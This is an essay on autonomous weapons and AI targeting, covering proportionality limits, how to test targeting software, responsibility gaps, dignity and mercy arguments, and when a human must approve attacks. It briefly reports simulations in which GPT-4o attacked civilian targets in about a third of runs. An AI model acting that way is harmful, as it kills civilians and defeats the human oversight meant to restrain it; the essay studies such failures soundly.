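Simulations like this are still useful for finding rules that work badly together. In this one, trust fell faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's role in an orderly way. An army could look for the same problem in an exercise with real staff. Assessing the quality of the judgments, though, would require real cases and an independent verdict on each.

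### Is there a standard to program?

If a quarter of the experts would stop at 50 deaths and another quarter would accept 500 or more, the human experiments arguably give developers no correct limit to program. Using the median would not solve this, because the law does not define "excessive" as whatever half of a sample would reject. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes applying the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. That might help train officers, but it would not give developers a limit to program.

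The disagreement may instead be a good reason to fix a rule in advance. At present, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty. Under a limit approved before the battle, officers would treat similar strikes alike, and people outside the unit could challenge the limit if the army published it. Without one, an army can declare the results acceptable afterwards. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025), an Israeli military spokesman in December 2023 called an estimated two civilian deaths for every Hamas fighter killed "tremendously positive". That ratio covered the war as a whole, so it could not show whether any particular strike was proportionate.

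The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The experiments undermine any claim that a machine has calculated the right number of deaths, but not the case for a limit so low that hardly anyone would object to it. The survey answers could help an army find such a limit. For the headquarters, about three-quarters of the officers who named a number would accept 30 deaths, whereas the median of 50 might be too high for almost half of them. An army should also count the people who would accept no deaths, whom the medians leave out. Given the gap between Americans and Israelis, it should ask experts from outside its own ranks too.

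Statman and colleagues found that experts agree only on extreme cases. They suggest that states might hold back from doubtful attacks unless their existence is at stake, in which case they should follow their best judgment. That exception could leave the rule with little effect, because governments at war readily say that their survival is at risk. JURIST reports that officials made this argument in defending civilian deaths in Gaza.

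Two Israeli lawyers responded to the study with different remedies. Mordechai Kremnitzer wants states to agree on a stricter test, under which the realistic military advantage must significantly outweigh the harm. He suggests that planners ask how many of their own civilians they would accept losing if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. He also suggests that lawyers and officers hold mock trials to build the precedents that courts have not supplied. The people who set the software's limits could answer Kremnitzer's question, though the software could not, and mock trials would produce cases on which to test the software.

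Amichai Cohen thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. He the rule mainly protects civilians by making commanders gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. Cohen says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the defendant had failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. A program could help by refusing to proceed until someone has recorded each step. But an army can take every precaution and still expect to kill 40 people for a trivial gain, so Cohen's approach also needs at least a rough limit.

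### Agreement, consistency and good outcomes

People who call a targeting system reliable may mean that it agrees with experts, that it treats similar cases alike, or that its use leads to fewer civilian deaths. A system can meet any one of these standards without meeting the other two.

Agreement with experts is a weak test when the experts disagree widely. For the headquarters, limits of 50 and 200 deaths both fall within the middle half of the academics' answers and of the officers'. A test that accepted anything in that range would pass both, although one allows four times as many deaths. Agreement is more useful in extreme cases, where it can identify a program that is plainly wrong, such as one that would kill a hundred civilians to destroy one parked lorry. Passing such an easy case is very little evidence that a program's judgment is good.

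A tester can check whether a program is consistent without knowing the correct answer. One way is to change the details that Statman and colleagues varied, such as the order of the cases, and see whether the program's answer stays the same. Another check comes from Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, who required that a strike never become less acceptable when its purpose becomes more important or its risk to others falls. One published version of a proportionality formula would fail this check because it rejects strikes that offer too much military advantage. Language models can fail the simpler check of behaving the same way in nearly identical scenarios. In Drinkall's simulations, GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of its runs, although the opening scenarios differed only in region.

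A consistent method can still make the same error every time. Just Security reports that Israeli estimates of how many people remain in a building are based on phone activity in 620 sectors of Gaza. The estimates treat all buildings in a sector alike, including one where nobody left.

Outcomes matter most to civilians, but they take the longest to measure. The result of one strike is weak evidence of how good the decision was, because luck also affects how many people die. Suppose a new system reduces the average number of civilian deaths per strike from 2 to 1.5. Even if each death were independent of the others, an army would need about 110 strikes with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need many more, because one bomb often kills a whole family. A system that never attacked would kill no civilians, so the comparison also has to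 include what the strikes achieved.

Different test results also need different responses. If a program gives different answers when someone reorders the cases, engineers can fix it before anyone uses it. If its harm estimates are too low, investigators can discover this by counting the dead after real strikes, and engineers can then correct the estimates. If it disagrees with half the experts about an enemy headquarters, there may be nothing to repair, and someone with the authority to set a limit has to choose one and take responsibility for it.

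## Whether a human must decide even if the machine errs less

Suppose trained soldiers kill 20 civilians by mistake in 1,000 attacks on lawful targets. An autonomous weapon achieves the same military results against the same targets but kills 10, with nobody approving its attacks. If a person had to approve each attack, the weapon would kill 15, because civilians would sometimes walk into the area during the delay. No army has shown that it has such a weapon, but the example isolates a moral question. Error rates alone would justify requiring approval if it brought the number of deaths below 10, but here it adds five deaths, so the requirement needs another justification.

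In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a treaty ban on autonomous weapons but accepts that killing fewer civilians would be a strong argument for them. He replies that an army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He is right about negligence, but if the deaths are honest mistakes and soldiers would cause twice as many, an army that sends soldiers instead is choosing the higher number of deaths.

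A weapon that kills fewer people per attack may still lead to more deaths overall. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller rejects most objections to these weapons but finds one persuasive: governments go to war more readily when they expect few casualties. If the army in the example made 2,500 attacks instead of 1,000, the weapon would kill 25 civilians. Heller adds that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. Requiring a human to approve each attack would do little to stop a government from starting a war, so this objection mainly supports tighter parliamentary control over that decision.

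### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's attack, and that armies should therefore not use such machines. His argument has three premises:

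1. An army may use a weapon only if some person can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers and the commander do not control what a highly autonomous weapon chooses to do, so it is unfair to blame them for it.
3. It makes no sense to blame the weapon.

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine kills someone and no one can be held responsible. Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to answer for their deaths. He says that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why.

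Heller replies that human soldiers leave gaps in responsibility too. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, even through gross negligence, commits no war crime, nor does a bombardier whose bombs the wind unexpectedly carries into a village. Heller thinks the important question is whether machines would make such unpunishable errors more often than people do. Sparrow also allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person.

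These two tests can give different answers. Suppose that 5 of the soldiers' 20 mistaken killings were reckless and the other 15 blameless, while all 10 of the weapon's were blameless. The weapon would then cause fewer deaths for which nobody can answer, 10 instead of 15, but they would make up all of its mistaken killings, compared with three-quarters of the soldiers'. A court might care about the proportion, because punishment deters other soldiers. People who live near the targets have more reason to care about the number of deaths.

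#### The commander who launches the weapon

Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming programmers. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what a machine that learns from experience will do, much as parents cannot answer for what their grown children do. Commanders are a harder case because they already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts blaming them in the same way for existing autonomous weapons, but thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully and too immature to blame.

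In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can stop or redirect after launch. He argues that a machine has no will of its own, and that a commander who sets the area, the hours and the type of target is using it to carry out a human decision. Suppose an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander could keep it away from farmland or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. If it still destroys a bulldozer, the commander knew of that risk and took it, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from.

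Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning during use. Sparrow's argument concerns machines that form and revise something like beliefs and desires, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the decision to launch the weapons they do want.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is a less natural basis for this. It makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's guilt to share. But an officer who launches a weapon without finding out how often it mistakes bulldozers for tanks has already acted wrongly, whatever it hits. Miller (2020), cited in Devitt (2022), similarly argues that a responsible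 commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, and restrict where and when it operates.

Others would look for responsibility beyond the officer who launches the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the whole chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Accepting responsibility this way cannot make a general guilty of something no one could have foreseen, but it can oblige the general to explain the deaths publicly, and anyone who expected to do that would have a strong reason to ask for test results first.

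#### Blaming the machine or the person who approves

Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a person, and losing it would matter as much as losing a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare no one. He is probably right that punishing a weapon makes no sense. But an army has less need to punish a machine than a soldier, because it can withdraw every weapon that runs the same software and correct the fault. Correcting the fault would not give the victims' families the condemnation a trial can provide.

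Requiring a human to approve each attack would not necessarily make anyone responsible for it. Sparrow sees difficulty in holding a pilot responsible for firing at an aircraft that software has wrongly labelled as hostile. Devitt holds that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. She warns that society is likely to punish operators anyway, and calls them "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whom the army has put in an impossible position. Wood thinks software that recommends targets can create a greater moral hazard than a tightly limited autonomous weapon, because people who simply defer to the software no longer decide anything.

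### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, said that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality" (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him as calling war without reflection "mechanical slaughter". He later wrote, in a passage that Heller quotes, that a machine cannot do justice to the decision to use force "even if it may be more accurate than humans", so his objection applies even to a weapon that halves the death toll.

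Sparrow develops the idea in *Robots and Respect* with an account of war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Put together, their argument is:

1. Killing someone in war is compatible with respect only if the killer relates to them as a person and acts because of something about them that makes them a lawful target.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it cannot understand what killing is.
3. When a machine selects the target, no human does it either.

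If all three are true, the killing is wrong even if it is lawful and the machine has made no mistake.

Heller objects that most modern killing would fail Nagel's test. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not relate to anyone on the ground as a person. Neither do soldiers who fire into an area where they think the enemy may be, or drone crews who attack groups of men because their behaviour fits a pattern. One could accept the test and condemn all of these, and Sparrow notes that many people feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range. But then the argument would no longer apply only to autonomous weapons. The argument also leaves out another way to show respect, which is to take more care not to kill someone by mistake.

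Nobody in this debate thinks that present machines understand death. Heller argues that they do not need to, because they apply rules people wrote and so do not decide to kill as a soldier does. A rifle does not understand death either, and on this view the person who sends the weapon is the one who must show respect.

The most important disagreement is whether that person can do so. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building hundreds of miles away seldom knows either. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. During the Cold War the US also had a deep-water mine that recognised Soviet submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at them. Heller points out that armed forces used such weapons for decades without serious ethical objection. *Robots and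 Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same title, calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

Sparrow concedes that one can see the weapon as the officer's tool, and that some relationship may exist between the officer and the people it kills. His final argument depends on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what expresses contempt. Since many people in surveys are hostile to letting robots kill, he concludes that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against the weapons weaker than critics would like.

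The argument is weaker still for the weapon in the example. People surveyed might answer differently if they were told that the machine would kill half as many civilians. Sparrow also treats the opinions of those in danger inconsistently. He discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to attacks by their own army, but dismisses this preference as coerced because they must choose between two threats. They did not choose to face either threat, but their view of which is worse should count for at least as much as the revulsion of people who face neither.

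Heller acknowledges that nobody can refute someone who simply believes death by machine is worse than a greater number of mistaken deaths. Many opponents hold that belief only up to a point. Heyns allowed in his 2013 report that there might be a duty to use machines if they could comply with the law better than humans. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who think machines cannot kill for the right reasons, accept that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh that objection.

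### Judgment and mercy

Heyns also argued that people can recognise when "a more lenient approach is called for", for instance when a soldier is surrendering, as Chamberlain (2013) reports. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, wants to protect "the freedom not to pull the trigger". Their argument can be stated as follows:

1. The law, and sometimes mercy, requires an attacker to hold fire in situations that nobody has described in advance.
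2. Only someone who understands the situation and is able to refuse can do this reliably.
3. That person must be involved in each attack, because whoever launched the weapon could not foresee the situation.

According to Heller, the law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but does not require mercy toward other enemy soldiers. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier walking in the open, enjoying the spring weather, and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller thinks such mercy is rare and may lead to more deaths later. He also notes that compassion cannot prevent mistaken identification, which by one estimate caused 70 per cent of the civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

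That estimate supports the weapon in the example, which makes fewer such mistakes. But the figures of 20 and 10 count only civilians killed by mistake. They leave out the enemy soldiers whom people spare and the civilians whom people kill out of anger or on orders. A comparison that counts the spared soldiers in favor of human control must also count these deliberate killings against it.

Software might handle some situations that call for restraint, for example if troops carried a beacon that signals surrender. Sparrow doubts this would solve the problem, because a machine may be unable to distinguish a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, or a sinking warship from one that can still fight. He also argues that having the machine contact a person in doubtful cases would not help, because a machine that cannot judge a case may not recognise that it is doubtful. He goes too far in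 treating the two tasks as equally hard. A machine can flag an unfamiliar scene without understanding it, although software that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer would give no warning.

#### Refusing an unlawful order

Human soldiers can refuse to carry out a massacre, but Heller argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its operator orders. He cites a design by Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor, in which changing the basic legal rules would require two people's permission. Soldiers often obey unlawful orders, so a machine with this restriction might be less likely to carry them out.

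The restriction lasts only as long as the people who control the software want to keep it. A government that orders soldiers to kill everyone in a town needs hundreds of them to obey. With a thousand autonomous weapons, it might need only the two people who can change the rules and someone to launch the weapons. A low error rate in ordinary use does not reduce this danger, and Wood's defence does not address it because he assumes that everyone is trying to follow the law. This danger is the best reason to keep people involved even when they make more mistakes than the machine, but it does not require the same person to approve every attack. An army could instead limit how many weapons one officer can launch and require separate units to agree to a larger release.

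#### Deciding before the battle

Heller thinks the person who prepares a weapon will often judge better than the person who watches it attack, because they have more time and are less tired and frightened. He therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target or type of target and establish beforehand that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

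Certification works well for anything people can predict, such as where farmers will be at night, but it cannot reveal that a particular soldier has just dropped a rifle. A person approving the attack might see this, but only if the sensors show it and there is time to look. Requiring approval where neither condition holds would lead to more civilian deaths without protecting anyone who surrenders.

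### Which decisions need a person

The three arguments lead to different oversight thresholds. The table shows what each would require of a person for three targets with no civilians nearby.

| Argument | Uncrewed missile | Tank with a crew | Soldier on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Approve the deployment | Approve the deployment | Approve the deployment |
| Dignity, read strictly | No approval for the target's sake | Approve each attack | Approve each attack |
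| Judgment | No approval of each attack | Be able to stop the attack | Approve each attack if surrender or injury would be visible |

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants, roughly, to ban machines from targeting people but leave them free to attack objects. None of the arguments leads exactly to that position, but there is still good reason to treat the two differently. People, unlike missiles, can surrender. A machine that attacks people also has to judge them by their clothes, their movements or what they carry, whereas one that attacks missiles or radars looks for equipment built for war. Sparrow points out that a machine might confuse a rifle with a folded umbrella, and that in many places men carry guns without belonging to any armed force.

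Heller would answer that recognising a uniform is also object recognition, and that the law allows attacks on soldiers who wear one. This narrows the difference in wars between regular armies, but it does not help with wounded soldiers or fighters in ordinary clothes.

Many military objects have people inside them. Sparrow thinks machines could reliably identify submarines, tanks and aircraft, but that is a point about accuracy. If dignity requires a person to decide before a machine kills a soldier on foot, it requires the same for a tank's crew. Nagel's principle, as Sparrow explains it, also protects bystanders who may die in an attack on something else. An argument from dignity should therefore distinguish attacks by whether they are likely to kill people. The line between people and objects makes more sense as a practical rule based on judgment, because surrender and injury are usually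 easier to miss in a person than in a vehicle that has stopped fighting.

In the example, requiring a human to approve each attack leads to five more civilian deaths per 1,000 attacks. If the people approving those attacks spared eight soldiers who had surrendered or could no longer fight, and whom the weapon would have killed, approval would save three lives on balance. If they spared only two, three more people would die than without approval. Civilians and soldiers may not deserve equal weight, but an army that proposes to remove the human should at least measure both effects. If it has measured neither, the strict default of human approval for each attack is safer when the targets are people. Where surrender is impossible and no civilians are present, it is enough for a human to approve the deployment.

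### Driverless cars and defibrillators

If machines that can kill were allowed only when someone could be blamed for each death, cities would have to ban driverless taxis, because a company may test its software well and still be unable to predict a fatal mistake. Yet people generally accept that the company can pay compensation and a regulator can take the cars off the road without finding anyone guilty. Sparrow demands that someone be to blame only for deaths in war, so he has to explain why deaths caused by cars are different.

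The explanation lies in the machine's purpose. Killing a pedestrian does not help a car complete its journey, but when a weapon misidentifies a farmer as a fighter, the attack is meant to kill him. Civilians who die because they were near a target are more like the pedestrian, since their deaths do not help the attack. But the attacker may expect those particular people to die and go ahead anyway, whereas the taxi company knows only that some accidents will happen over millions of miles.

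Defibrillators show that deliberate force is not enough to raise the objection. The device sends a dangerous shock through a person because software has classified a heart rhythm, and like a weapon, it has no understanding of death. But the shock is for that person's own benefit. A patient with an implanted device has usually agreed to it, and someone who collapses at a station would almost certainly want the shock. Consent cannot be the whole explanation, because driverless cars do not raise the objection either, and pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with them. Both machines differ from a weapon in that neither harms someone as a means to somebody else's goal.

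The difference does not depend on war either. An automatic gun on a prison fence would raise the same objections as a weapon that attacks soldiers, even if it never shot a visitor by mistake. A car would begin to raise them if its maker programmed it to choose whom to hit by age or sex.

Wood expects his argument about control to apply, with some changes, in medicine and transport. It fits an implanted defibrillator well, because a cardiologist chooses the settings in advance. The argument from judgment also applies. A defibrillator can't detect that a patient is dying of another illness and no longer wants treatment, so it can keep shocking them. Doctors can turn off the shocks at the patient's request. Someone must be able to make that decision, even though nobody needs to approve each shock.
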